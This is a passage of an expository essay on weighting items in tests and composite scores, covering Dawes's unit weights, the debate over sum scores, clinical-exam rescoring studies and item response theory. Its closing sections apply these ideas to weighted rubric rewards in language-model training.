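| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades in graduate school | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Dawes counts the graduate school grades as two studies because two sets of judges predicted them, but the students and the statistical results are the same. He also includes a laboratory task in which people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and grayness. On this task, equal weights and the best possible linear weights both reached 0.97. This tie is expected because the experimenters' formula for the value treated the three features alike, so it is weak evidence about problems where the right weights differ.

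Results from the three remaining data sets are mixed. Equal weights beat regression on new cases for both groups of students. Dawes attributes this to small samples and advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor before trusting regression weights. The study of grades had nine cases per predictor. The study of faculty ratings had about 18 in the half of the sample used to estimate the weights, so his explanation fits it less well. However, a correlation measured on about 55 students can easily be off by 0.1, which is the difference between the two methods.

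For the psychiatric patients, there were 78 cases per predictor, and regression predicted clearly better than equal weights. Its correlation of 0.46 corresponds to 21% of the variance and the 0.34 for equal weights to 12%, so equal weighting lost nearly half of the variance that regression explained. This is probably because the predictors, which were scores on a personality questionnaire, differed in sign. Psychosis was more likely when the schizophrenia and paranoia scores were high and the depression score was low. Disturbed patients tend to score high on many such scales at once, so reversing the depression score to make every predictor point toward psychosis would create negative correlations between predictors, and weights matter most when predictors are negatively correlated.

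Dawes says that the problem of finding the best weights has a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones do almost as well. His random weights have a c of about 0.76, so with uncorrelated predictors the formula gives a correlation of about 0.80 between a randomly weighted composite and an equally weighted one. In the four data sets, including the ellipses, the random formulas kept between 81% and 88% of the correlation that equal weights achieved, so careless weights still predict somewhat worse.

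Equal weighting also requires comparable units. Dawes standardized every variable first and calls equal weighting nonsensical otherwise. Among realistic applicants, scores on the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, ran from about 500 to 800 and grade averages ran from 3.0 to 4.0, so grades would have almost no influence on a plain sum of the two.

In one of Dawes's examples, the weights expressed only what people cared about, and there was no outcome to predict. When the Denver police wanted a new bullet in 1974, Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the candidates on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally and found a bullet that was better than the old one in every respect. The city council accepted it. But Dawes adds in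 a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering, because every other bullet had an alternative that was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on one of them. Any sensible weights would have led to one of the eight. The right weights were therefore needed to choose among the eight, but not to improve on the old bullet.

### When weights matter

Unequal weights affect the total more when there are only a few components. Dawes gives the case of two uncorrelated scores, X and Y. The totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 with each other, and each correlates at 0.95 with the plain sum. If two designers disagree about which score should count double, their totals will therefore differ much more from each other than either does from an equally weighted total.

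Unequal weights change total scores more when the scores being added are negatively correlated. If two scores have weights of 3 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the weighted and unweighted totals have a correlation of 0.96. If the two scores instead have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the totals drops to 0.76. Thoroughness and brevity in an essay might be negatively correlated. Writers who score higher on one would tend to score lower on the other, so most of the differences between writers would cancel in the unweighted total, and unequal weights would bring those differences back.

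The correlation also depends on how much the weights vary, and a few very large weights increase that variation more than many moderate differences do. Suppose a test has ten items with a common correlation of 0.2. If nine items have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 10, c is 1.4 and the weighted total correlates 0.80 with the unweighted total. The weights for the importance labels that Gunjal and colleagues attached to rubric criteria vary much less, from 0.3 to 1.0. If their four weights occur equally often, c is about 0.37, and for criteria of equal variance the correlation would be 0.94 even if the criteria were uncorrelated.

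Rozeboom's main contribution was to notice that the effect of weighting depends not only on the average correlation between items but also on whether the heavily weighted items are concentrated in one group of related items. Suppose a test has 20 items in two blocks of ten, perhaps algebra and geometry, with a correlation of 0.5 between items in the same block and none between the blocks. Half the items get a weight of 3 and half a weight of 1, so c is 0.5. If the heavy items are evenly divided between algebra and geometry, the weighted and unweighted totals have a correlation of 0.99. If all the heavy items are algebra, the correlation is 0.89, the same as for two uncorrelated scores with weights of 3 and 1, because the test in effect consists of two such scores. Alpha for this test is 0.86, so a respectable alpha doesn't rule out the larger effect.

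For the worst case, Rozeboom replaces 1 − α in his approximation with a ratio of two variances. The first principal component of a set of items is the weighted sum that captures as much of their variance as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of the rest. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of these two components, the lowest squared correlation that an unlucky choice of weights can produce is approximately

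1 / [1 + c²(λ₂ / λ₁)].

This holds when the designer has oriented the items so that they correlate positively on the whole. When one component dominates, λ₂ / λ₁ is small and the choice of weights makes little difference. In the algebra and geometry example, the ratio is 1. Rozeboom therefore sees little reason to prefer equal weights in general, but he accepts that on a fairly long and coherent test, "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort."

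Even when weighted and unweighted totals are highly correlated, switching between them can change many decisions at a cutoff. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) draws the opposite conclusion from Wilks's theorem. It argues that weights are irrelevant when an employer picks the best candidates from the top of a list, since the order stays almost constant. But suppose 1,000 candidates compete for 100 places and their totals are normally distributed. If the weighted and unweighted totals correlate at 0.99, switching from one to the other replaces about 9 of the 100 successful candidates. At 0.95 it replaces about 22, and at 0.89 about 32.

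Most of these candidates are close to the cutoff on both totals, so an employer who only wants a capable group loses little by choosing the wrong ones. Chance would also have moved many of them. On the 50-item test with r = 0.2, switching to a different set of equally suitable questions would change about 27 of the 100 people selected. The weights still matter to the 9 people who lose their places because of them.

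The correlation between weighted and unweighted totals does not show how weighting changes the number of candidates who reach a fixed pass mark. Suppose candidates average 80% on one half of an exam and 40% on the other. With equal weights, the average total is 60%. It falls to 50% if the harder half counts three times as much, and rises to 70% if the easier half does. The ranking might hardly change, while the number of candidates above a pass mark of 55% changes a great deal. Critics of Dawes and Corrigan similarly objected that correlation ignores how serious each kind of wrong decision is. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, such as which applicants to admit or which airport site to use, and that correlation suits them because it reflects ranks. This is a fair reply for admissions with a fixed number of places, but it does not help an examiner who has to decide whether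 someone is competent.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists still debate unit weighting, but the debate has moved from predicting outcomes to measuring traits. They disagree about whether to measure a trait with a sum score, which is the total of the item scores on a test or questionnaire, or with an estimate from a statistical model. The model assumes that an unobserved trait, called a latent variable, influences the answers to all the items, and it typically gives the items unequal weights.

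One widely used model shows where the weights come from. Let θ be a person's level on the trait, aⱼ the discrimination of item j and dⱼ its difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is

P(xⱼ = 1) = exp[aⱼ(θ − dⱼ)] / (1 + exp[aⱼ(θ − dⱼ)]).

Given θ, the answers to different items are independent, so the probability of a set of answers is the product of the probabilities for the items. In that product, the answers and θ appear together only in the factor exp[θ(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)]. The weighted sum in this factor, whose weights are the discriminations, therefore contains all the information the answers give about θ. If all the discriminations are equal, the model reduces to the one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, and the number of items a person got right contains all that information, regardless of which items they were.

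McNeish and Wolf (2020) criticized the routine use of sum scores, arguing that adding up items assumes a very restrictive model of this kind. Defenders replied that a sum requires no such assumption, and that researchers should check whether the items measure a single trait. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) point out that people with higher sums have higher levels of the trait on average in a wide variety of models, including many where the sum does not contain all the information about the trait. They also argue that a test score gets its value from predicting events and behavior that matter in practice. In their simulation, sums of right-or-wrong items predicted the underlying trait at least as well as model-based estimates, especially when the analyst did not know the exact form of the model. As Wainer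 pointed out for regression, the quality of estimated weights depends on how well they are estimated.

McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it applies to what psychologists usually do. The guarantee about ordering applies to right-or-wrong items that measure one trait. In one review he cites, 4% of studies used two-option answers and 81% used graded scales such as "disagree" to "agree". The guarantee fails for graded answers, although he grants that the resulting errors tend to be mild. The errors become serious when the items measure several traits, as they did in 73% of the 1,409 factor analyses in another review. McNeish adds that most researchers who add up items do so because it is easy and everyone else does it, without having weighed the arguments for it.

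The two sides disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept the plain sum as a sound way to rank people when the items are scored right or wrong and measure one trait. McNeish worries mainly about totals that combine several traits, and Rozeboom found that equally and unequally weighted totals can diverge in that same case.

In this dispute, the best weights are those that give the most accurate measure of a trait, regardless of each item's importance. A question about a fatal drug interaction may separate strong from weak medical students no better than a question about the history of the stethoscope. A measurement model would give both the same weight, while an examiner might want the first to count ten times as much. Classical test theory, the older framework that Sijtsma and colleagues defend, allows every item on a test to measure something different,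 so it doesn't rule out adding up such questions. But the less the questions have in common, the more the students' ranking depends on the weights, and choosing equal weights is as much a judgment about importance as choosing any others.

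## Studies that weighted items by judged importance

To test how weighting items by judged importance affects scores, researchers usually score existing answers with and without the weights. They can then compare how closely the two sets of scores correlate, whether the weights make scores more reliable, and whether the weighted scores agree more closely with outside evidence of the same ability.

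### School tests

Wang and Stanley reviewed the research on school and aptitude tests in 1970. They concluded that weighting has the most effect when there are only a few components and these are relatively independent, which agrees with the algebra. Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004) quote this conclusion in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*.

Childs and colleagues' own study used a ninth-grade mathematics test from Ontario. The testing agency's policy was that multiple-choice items, short answers and extended problems should contribute to the total in the ratio 2:2:6, a judgment about question types rather than single items. On one version, taken by 1,256 students, extended problems carried 96 of the 141 points, or 68%, so the policy only reduced their share to 60%. On another version, taken by 1,188 students, they carried 66%. Totals weighted by this policy correlated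 with unweighted totals at 0.998 on the first version and 1.000 on the second. Two other ratios, which gave extended problems 80% or 40% of the points, produced correlations of at least 0.97.

Scores became less reliable as the weights moved away from the test's own design. The average standard error of a student's score was 4% to 12% larger under the other two ratios than under 2:2:6. Childs and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that raising the weight of some items produced larger errors than adding more items of the same kind. Doubling an answer's weight doubles its random error, which quadruples its error variance. Adding a second, similar question also doubles the points, but the error variance only doubles because the two questions' errors are independent.

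More reliable scores can correlate less with an outside criterion. Childs and colleagues describe a case from Rudner (2001) in which a multiple-choice section was more reliable than a written section but correlated less with the criterion. Giving the written section more weight could then make the total score less reliable but more valid.

### Clinical examinations

Medical schools and licensing bodies often test clinical skills with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through stations, each with a task such as examining a patient or explaining a diagnosis, and an examiner fills in a checklist. Some checklists give more points for more important steps. *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills* describes a suturing checklist at a veterinary school in Hannover that gives 1 point for holding the instruments correctly, 2 for placing the knots beside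 the wound and 3 for keeping everything sterile.

In *Weighting checklist items and station components on a large-scale OSCE*, Sandilands, Gotzmann and colleagues (2014) compared four scoring models of varying complexity on three administrations of a Canadian licensing examination. The simpler models, which made little or no use of experts' weights, gave reliability and pass rates similar to those of the complex model. Their scores also correlated strongly with the complex model's, and few candidates' pass or fail results changed. The researchers recommend that experts spend their time on other parts of test development.

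In a larger American study, *A comparison of alternative item weighting strategies on the data gathering component*, Kahraman, Clauser and Margolis (2008) rescored checklists from 21,140 people who took the clinical skills part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The official weights came from experts' judgments of each item's importance, and the alternatives included equal weights and weights from a regression. Scores based on the experts' weights agreed better than equally weighted scores with outside measures of clinical knowledge and written patient notes. Regression weights produced even better agreement, and more reliable scores than the experts' weights.

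Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), at the University of Leeds, make the fullest case for expert weights. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, they rescored a final-year medical examination with about 267 candidates and 13 stations. Each checklist had 7 to 14 items. The table shows how they simplified three of them.

| Checklist item | Points in the real exam | Points after rescoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
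| Explores the burden on a carer and acknowledges the strain | 0, 2 or 4 | 0, 0 or 1 |
| Explores history of falls and risk of pressure ulcers | 0, 1 or 4 | 0, 0 or 1 |
| Adequate hand hygiene | 0 or 2 | 0 or 1 |

They also recalculated the pass mark for each scheme. At each station, every candidate receives a checklist score and an overall grade from 0 (fail) to 4 (excellent). A straight line fitted to these scores and grades predicts the checklist score of a candidate with a borderline grade of 1, and this becomes the station's pass mark. So if new weights generally lower a station's scores, its pass mark falls too.

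Eight candidates, or 3%, got a different result. Five passed under simple scoring and failed under the real scheme, and three did the reverse. Failing meant taking another 12 stations. Homer and colleagues did not report the correlation between the two totals, but if the totals were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.98 would give 3% of candidates a different result.

Homer and colleagues put more emphasis on their estimate that the weights changed the decision for about 30% of borderline candidates. They assumed that a tenth of all candidates were borderline, so the 3% of candidates whose decisions changed made up 30% of the borderline group. If they had assumed a fifth, the same eight people would have made up 15%. They also criticize studies that find no effect for sometimes looking only at overall pass rates rather than individual decisions. This criticism doesn't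 apply to Sandilands and colleagues, who checked individual decisions.

Reliability was 0.69 with the real weights and 0.68 without. At that reliability, and again assuming a normal distribution, a different but equally suitable set of 13 stations would change the result for about 12% of candidates, four times as many as the weights did. At the median station, checklist scores shared 53% of their variance with the overall grades under the real scheme and 51% under the simple one, a difference too consistent across stations to be due to chance. But the grades and the checklist scores are based on the same performance, so the grades are a weaker criterion than the separate knowledge scores in the American study.

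The larger problem is that the simple scheme removed partial credit as well as importance weights. For example, a candidate who cleans her hands and does the first two tasks in the table adequately but not well earns 5 of 10 points in the real exam and 1 of 3 after rescoring. Another candidate, who handles the carer well but fails the other two items, earns 4 of 10 points and also 1 of 3, so the first candidate's lead of 10 percentage points becomes a tie. If every item had a maximum of 1 but kept its partial credit, she would earn a half, a quarter and 1, and would lead by 58% to 33%. Removing the importance weights alone would therefore widen her lead, and the tie results from the loss of partial credit. That loss could also explain some or all of the eight changed decisions and of the small gain in agreement with the grades.

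### Personality and quality-of-life questionnaires

The Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory is a questionnaire for diagnosing personality disorders and other psychiatric conditions. Its second edition, the MCMI-II, introduced weights that give more points to answers its developer considered more central to a disorder. Streiner and Miller (1989) argued in *The MCMI-II* that the weights might hardly affect the questionnaire's measurement properties, could lower its validity as easily as raise it, and would certainly make it harder to score.

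Streiner, Goldberg and Miller (1993), in *MCMI-II Item Weights*, scored the answers of 134 patients with and without item weights. For every scale, the weighted and unweighted versions correlated above 0.90. The same answer can count toward several scales, but giving it more points on some than on others did not significantly lower the correlations between scales, so the weights did little to separate the disorders. They conclude that weighting makes the test less accessible to clinicians without making it a better measure.

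However, a correlation just above 0.90 is lower than those in the school tests, and could matter to a patient. If a clinic selected the highest-scoring tenth on a scale with that correlation, switching scoring methods would replace roughly three in ten of the people selected. Testing whether the weighted scores select the right people more often requires an outside criterion, such as an independent diagnosis, because correlations between two versions of a scale don't show which is more accurate.

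In some quality-of-life questionnaires, respondents set the weights. They rate how satisfied they are with areas such as health, family and housing, and how important each area is, and the two ratings are multiplied. The way respondents rank then depends partly on where the satisfaction scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. On scales from 1 to 6, someone who is very dissatisfied with a very important area scores 1 × 6 = 6, and someone who is very satisfied with an unimportant one scores 6 × 1 = 6. If 3.5 is first subtracted from the satisfaction ratings to center them on zero, the scores become −15 and 2.5. Such a shift can change the ranking because each person has different weights, a problem that fixed exam weights do not have.

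Respondents may also already account for importance when they rate their satisfaction. A person who cares nothing about gardening will rarely be very dissatisfied with her garden. If people give middling ratings to areas they care little about and extreme ratings to areas that matter to them, the important areas already contribute more to the differences between respondents' unweighted totals. Multiplying the ratings by importance would then count importance twice.

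### The difficulty of rating importance

Weighting items has small effects partly because of arithmetic, but importance ratings also have weaknesses. John and Edwards (1978) reviewed methods for obtaining weights and called this step the most difficult task in applying decision-analysis models. Direct methods ask judges to rank the attributes, compare them in pairs or assign numbers to them. Indirect methods ask judges to evaluate whole options and then infer the weights from those evaluations.

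One difficulty is that "important" has several meanings. A medical topic may be important because doctors meet it often, because other knowledge depends on it, or because ignorance of it could kill someone. *Standard setting anchor statements*, a trial of methods for setting pass marks, suggests having judges rate such aspects separately, partly to keep them from promoting their own specialties. The choice of meaning can greatly affect the weights. *The problem with composite indicators* describes an American index of hospital safety that originally weighted incidents largely by how common they were. Pressure ulcers counted 18 times as much as hip fractures after surgery, with no allowance for how much each harms a patient.

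When judges disagree, averaging their ratings makes the weights more similar. If one judge rates two skills 3 and 1 and another rates them 1 and 3, both skills get the same weight, 2. Using a single judge would preserve the differences, but some of them would reflect that judge's quirks.

Ratings may also bunch near the top of the scale, because test writers have already left out most of what seemed unimportant. Suppose judges rate 20 items from 1 to 3, and the items have equal variances and every pair correlates at 0.2. If the judges use the three ratings equally often, the weighted and unweighted totals correlate at 0.986. If they give 16 of the items a 3, two a 2 and two a 1, the correlation rises to 0.995. Most of the judgment about importance went into choosing the 20 items, and comparing two ways of scoring those items cannot show its effect.

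### Reasons to weight anyway

Homer and colleagues make a similar point in defense of weighting. Deciding which parts of a clinical encounter to score, and whether to merge several steps into one item, already determines how much each part counts. Experts therefore judge importance even when they don't assign points, and weighting adds less work than its critics suggest. This is a good reason to think about importance when writing a station. It supports their stronger claim, that expert weights will produce more valid results, less well, because that claim needs evidence that the experts' judgments are right.

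A testing program may also need weights to make its scores match what it says the test covers. Childs and colleagues mention a state that used many multiple-choice questions and only a few written ones because written answers cost more to mark. The state wanted the results to emphasize the skills in the written questions, so it needed weights to correct the imbalance. Or a program may want to tell the public that each type of question counts in proportion to the time allowed for it. That claim can be true of the points assigned even if the weights barely change how test-takers rank, but it doesn't describe the questions' effective weights.

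One English scheme for rating patients' experience of hospitals left its survey questions unweighted for lack of "robust, objective evidence" on which to base weights. *The problem with composite indicators* argues that the same objection applies to equal weights. The choice of weights can matter much more for hospitals than on a long exam, because few hospitals do equally well on every measure. According to the paper, different weights might let a hospital reach almost any rank.

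However, a large weight is a poor way to handle a step when nothing should make up for failing it. Some medical schools require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations as well as reach an overall mark, so that excellent work at a few stations cannot make up for failure at many others. *Variations on a theme* (Wilkinson and Cuevas, 1997) examines this choice between compensatory standards, which let strengths offset weaknesses, and conjunctive standards, which require a pass on each part. A conjunctive rule can make sterile technique essential without anyone having to decide how many points it is worth.

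### Announced marks and effort

Weights can also tell candidates what to study, and they can matter for this purpose even if they have little effect on the ranking. A student might divide her time between a 10-point topic and a 2-point topic to earn as many points as she can. If every doubling of study time adds the same fraction of a topic's points, she should spend five times as long on the 10-point topic. If the fraction she earns grows with the square root of the time, she should spend 25 times as long on it. Her best split depends on the topics' nominal weights and how quickly study raises her score, not on each topic's share of the variance among candidates.

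Rescoring studies cannot detect a change in how students prepare, because the weights vary only after the students have finished learning. At Leeds, the examiners did not see the point values, which the school applied after the exam. The school also keeps its scoring sheets secret, so the students could not have studied according to the exact points. A weighted reward in reinforcement learning affects the model while it is still learning, so it is more like marks announced at the start of a course than a new scoring key applied at the end.

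Payment schemes for doctors use weights openly as incentives. Acumen's *Optimal Pay-for-Performance Scores* (2011) recommends weighting each illness in a doctor's overall efficiency score by its expected total cost, because of the incentives this creates. Suppose a doctor treats 50 patients with an illness that should cost $200 each and five with one that should cost $4,000 each. The first illness would count ten times as much as the second if weighted by number of patients, but half as much if weighted by expected cost. Weighting by cost therefore gives the doctor more reason to look for savings where more money is at stake.

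Among physicians who treated Medicare patients in Oregon in 2003, the choice of weights significantly changed individual rankings. But Acumen calculated those rankings from care the doctors had already given, so the result only shows how weights affect scores. Any effect of the weights on behavior is still a prediction. To test it, a researcher would have to announce different weights to comparable groups of doctors or students in advance and then record how each group used its time.

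## How item difficulty interferes with item weights

An experiment on announced weights would also have to account for question difficulty. Examiners tend to give harder questions more points, so students who concentrate on the 10-point topics may be responding to the difficulty rather than the points. Difficulty also changes a question's effective weight, even when its points stay the same.

### Pass rates and effective weights

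Take an item that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be its pass rate, the proportion of candidates who get it right. The average score is also p. A proportion p of the candidates score 1 − p above the average, and the rest score p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Making the item worth 4 points multiplies its standard deviation by 4.

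| Pass rate | Variance, 1-point item | Standard deviation, 1-point item | Standard deviation, 4-point item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.210 | 0.46 | 1.83 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An item's pass rate hardly affects the spread of its scores between 30% and 70%, but affects it a great deal near 0% or 100%. Suppose 95% of candidates pass a 4-point item and 50% pass a 1-point item. The weighted standard deviations are 0.87 and 0.50, so a 4 to 1 ratio in points becomes about 1.7 to 1 in spread. For the spreads to have a 4 to 1 ratio, the easy item would have to be worth 9.2 points.

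Even 1.7 to 1 probably overstates the easy item's influence. An effective weight also depends on the item's correlation with the total, and an item that nearly everyone passes can't correlate strongly with the total because it only separates the bottom few candidates from the rest. If the totals follow a bell curve and both items depend equally strongly on the same ability, an item's covariance with the total is proportional to the height of the curve at the cutoff between passing and failing the item. That height is 0.103 for a pass rate of 95% and 0.399 for 50%. Multiplying each height by the item's points gives 0.41 for the 4-point item and 0.40 for the 1-point item, so their effective weights are practically the same.

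A prompt's pass rate also affects how strongly the prompt changes a language model during training, but the effect depends on the algorithm as well as the variance.

### Points as a sign of difficulty

Questions that demand more work often carry more points. On the Ontario mathematics test that Childs and colleagues studied, the more complex extended problems had more score levels. For *GCSE science* (2017), Ofqual, the English exam regulator, asked science teachers to judge exam questions and told them to use the marks in brackets as a guide to the depth of answer required. Points therefore reflect difficulty and effort as well as importance, so an effect that seems to come from one may come from another, a problem statisticians call confounding.

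The strength of the confounding depends partly on what "difficult" means. Suppose a question has six steps worth one mark each, and a student has a 70% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. On average she earns 70% of the marks, the same as on a 1-mark question with a 70% pass rate, but her chance of earning all six is only 12%. In practice that chance would be higher, because someone who gets one step right is more likely to get the next one right. Yu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so a long question can be hard for a model even if each step is easy.

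The questions worth the most points are not always the hardest, judging by average marks. On one version of the Ontario test, students earned 92% of the marks on the extended problems and 70% on the multiple-choice items. Some students left questions blank, so these averages come from different numbers of students, but they are a reason to measure how points relate to difficulty in each set of questions instead of assuming a relation.

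A strong relation between difficulty and points can produce a convincing false result. For example, a model trained with the same reward for every question might raise its pass rate from 30% to 50% on hard questions and from 90% to 92% on easy ones. If 80% of the 10-point questions are hard and only 20% of the 2-point questions are, the average gain is 16.4 percentage points on the 10-point questions and 5.6 on the 2-point questions. Anyone who compared the gains only by point value would think the model had learned to favor valuable questions.

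Comparing a weighted training run with an unweighted one removes the gains that the two runs share, but it doesn't separate the effect of importance from that of difficulty. Larger rewards for 10-point questions are mostly larger rewards for hard questions, so a weight based on difficulty alone might have worked just as well. This doesn't matter to a designer who only wants more points on the same kind of exam, but it does matter to someone who wants to conclude that the model will put important tasks first in a field where those tasks are easy.

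### Separating points from difficulty

Researchers can match questions on difficulty by pairing each 10-point question with a 2-point question that the model passed equally often before training, then comparing the gains within pairs. This requires good estimates of the pass rates. With eight attempts per question, a true pass rate of 50% will often be measured as 38% or 63%. If the 10-point questions are harder on average, one that the model passed four times out of eight is probably harder than its measured pass rate suggests, and a 2-point question with the same measured rate is probably easier. In fresh attempts, the model would then tend to do better on the 2-point question even without training. Researchers can avoid mistaking this gap for an effect of training by using one set of attempts to form the pairs and a second set as the baseline.

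Stratifying wastes less data because it keeps questions that lack a close partner. The researcher sorts the questions into bands by pass rate and compares 10-point with 2-point questions within each band. In the imaginary training run, both kinds gain 20 percentage points in the hard band and 2 in the easy band, so the apparent advantage of the 10-point questions disappears.

Or a regression can include both predictors:

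gain = b₀ + b₁ × points + b₂ × pass rate before training.

Here b₁ estimates the extra gain per point among equally difficult questions. The estimate becomes unstable when points and pass rate are closely related. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of b₁ is 5.3 times what it would be with no correlation, so the data must include enough easy questions worth many points and hard questions worth few. A straight line may also fit badly, because the pass rate cannot rise on a question the model always passes and may not rise on one it never passes.

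A designer who controls the weights can run a stronger check by shuffling them among questions with similar pass rates and training a second model on the shuffled weights. Shuffling preserves the weights' relationship to difficulty but removes their relationship to importance. If the model trained on the real weights does better on the important questions, difficulty can't be the reason.

All of these designs need the pass rate of the model in training. Teachers' judgments of difficulty are a poor substitute. In the Ofqual study, teachers saw two questions at a time and chose the one on which a 16-year-old would find it harder to get full marks. The study regressed the gap between judged difficulty and students' actual results on features of 600 to 700 questions per subject. Teachers overrated the difficulty of questions that needed long answers, had many words or required a calculation.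 Each extra 100 words added between 0.8 and 1.1 logits to the judged difficulty beyond what the results justified. One logit, a unit of log-odds, turns an even split between judges into 73 to 27.

Some of this bias may come from the instructions, because the teachers judged the chance of full marks while the results were average marks. The features explained 36% to 44% of the variance in the gap. Ofqual left the number of marks out of the regression because it expected marks to correlate with question type. A researcher faces the same problem with points and pass rates.

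Students' results can't replace a model's pass rate either. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared the pass rates of human test-takers with the probabilities that 18 language models gave to the right answers. The correlations were highest on a set of English reading questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On some fourth-grade history questions, certain models were more confident about the ones that students were expected to find harder.

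### Ability, difficulty and the item curve

A pass rate depends on both the item and the people who take it. Most beginners may fail a question that 95% of final-year students pass. Item response theory, the source of the unequal weights in the dispute over sum scores, separates the item's effect from the group's. It gives every person an ability, θ, and every item a curve that shows the probability of a right answer at each level of ability.

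The model in that dispute was the two-parameter logistic model. An item's difficulty, dⱼ, is the ability at which a person has an even chance of success, and its discrimination, aⱼ, sets how steeply the curve rises there. With Pⱼ for the probability of a right answer, the model is simplest when written in log-odds:

log[Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)] = aⱼ(θ − dⱼ).

For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the probability of success is 50% at ability 0, 73% at ability 1 and 88% at ability 2. Raising the discrimination to 2 changes these to 50%, 88% and 98%. Raising the difficulty instead moves the curve to the right without changing its shape.

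Items on real tests have been found to differ in discrimination. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, the chapter that set out the two-parameter logistic model in detail, cites data from 3,805 people who took five language tests. The average correlation between an item and its test was about 0.5. Sampling error alone would give these correlations a standard deviation of less than 0.02, but the actual standard deviations were 0.09 to 0.12. Even without the most and least discriminating 5% of items, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.67, which corresponds to a nearly threefold range in discrimination. Lord (1967), in *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test*, applied a version of the model that allows for guessing and also found substantial variation.

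### The weights that measure ability best

Let X = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ be a weighted total, where xⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A good total should distinguish a person of ability θ from someone slightly more able. A small increase in ability raises the expected total at the rate w₁P₁′ + … + wₙPₙ′, where Pⱼ′ is the slope of item j's curve at θ. The total also varies by chance. Given θ, the answers are independent, so their variances add up, and each is Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) multiplied by wⱼ². Birnbaum defines the information in the total as the squared rate divided by this variance:

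I(θ) = (w₁P₁′ + … + wₙPₙ′)² / [w₁²P₁(1 − P₁) + … + wₙ²Pₙ(1 − Pₙ)].

More weight on item j helps in proportion to Pⱼ′ and adds noise in proportion to wⱼPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ). At the best weights, these must be in the same ratio for every item, because otherwise moving a little weight from one item to another would increase the information. The best weights are therefore proportional to

Pⱼ′ / [Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)],

which is the slope of the item's log-odds.

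In the two-parameter logistic model, the log-odds of a correct answer are linear in ability with slope aⱼ, so the best weight is again the discrimination, whatever the item's difficulty and the person's ability. With equal discriminations, as in the Rasch model, the plain sum is best. Difficulty doesn't affect the weight because Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) is a factor of both the slope of the curve and the variance, and so cancels. An item that is much too easy for a person provides little information about their ability, but it also adds little noise to the score.

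Importance weights can make a test less precise, as the earlier pair of items shows. Suppose both items have a discrimination of 1, and a person has a 95% chance of answering the easy item correctly and a 50% chance on the other. With equal weights, the information is 0.0475 + 0.25, or about 0.30. With a weight of 4 on the easy item and 1 on the other, it falls to 0.19. The second item alone would provide 0.25, so at this level of ability the test measures less precisely with the 4-point item than without it.

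On a test whose items all have the same discrimination and pass rate, unequal weights multiply the information by 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the coefficient of variation of the weights. Tripling the weights of half the items leaves 80% of the information, as if the examiner had dropped one question in five. The proportion is the same for any test length, but a long test still measures accurately after this loss, which is why the ranking on 50 items hardly changed in the earlier example.

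### When the best weight depends on ability

The log-odds are a straight line only for the logistic curve. Multiple-choice items need a different one, because even someone who knows nothing can guess. Let L be the logistic probability that a person knows the answer and g the chance that a guess succeeds, so that

P = L + (1 − L)g.

The slope of the log-odds is then a × L / P. The best weight is therefore the discrimination, a, multiplied by L / P, the probability that someone who answered correctly knew the answer rather than guessed it. With four options and g = 0.25, this probability is 0.31 for someone with a 10% chance of knowing the answer and 0.97 for someone with a 90% chance. A hard item should therefore count for much less when the test-taker is weak. Birnbaum notes that the formula for the curve can fit the data even if people don't literally either know the answer or guess.

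Much smaller departures from the logistic curve also matter. An older model uses the cumulative normal curve, which, with suitable scaling, differs from the logistic by less than 0.01 at every level of ability, so telling the two apart would take thousands of people at each level. Yet under the normal curve, the best weight for an item with a 95% chance of success is 1.36 times the best weight for an equally discriminating item with a 50% chance, while under the logistic curve the two weights are the same. The rule that weights should ignore difficulty therefore depends on the logistic curve, and test data may not be able to show that this curve is the right one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies the normal curve to rubrics and proves that once criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is best at every level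 of quality.

*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) also allows curves that fall over part of their range, where the chance of a right answer drops as ability rises. This could happen if moderately able students notice a complication that weaker ones miss, but only the best can resolve it. The scoring rule weights each answer by the slope of the log-odds at the person's estimated ability, so where the curve falls, a right answer counts against the person.

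### Measurement weights and importance weights

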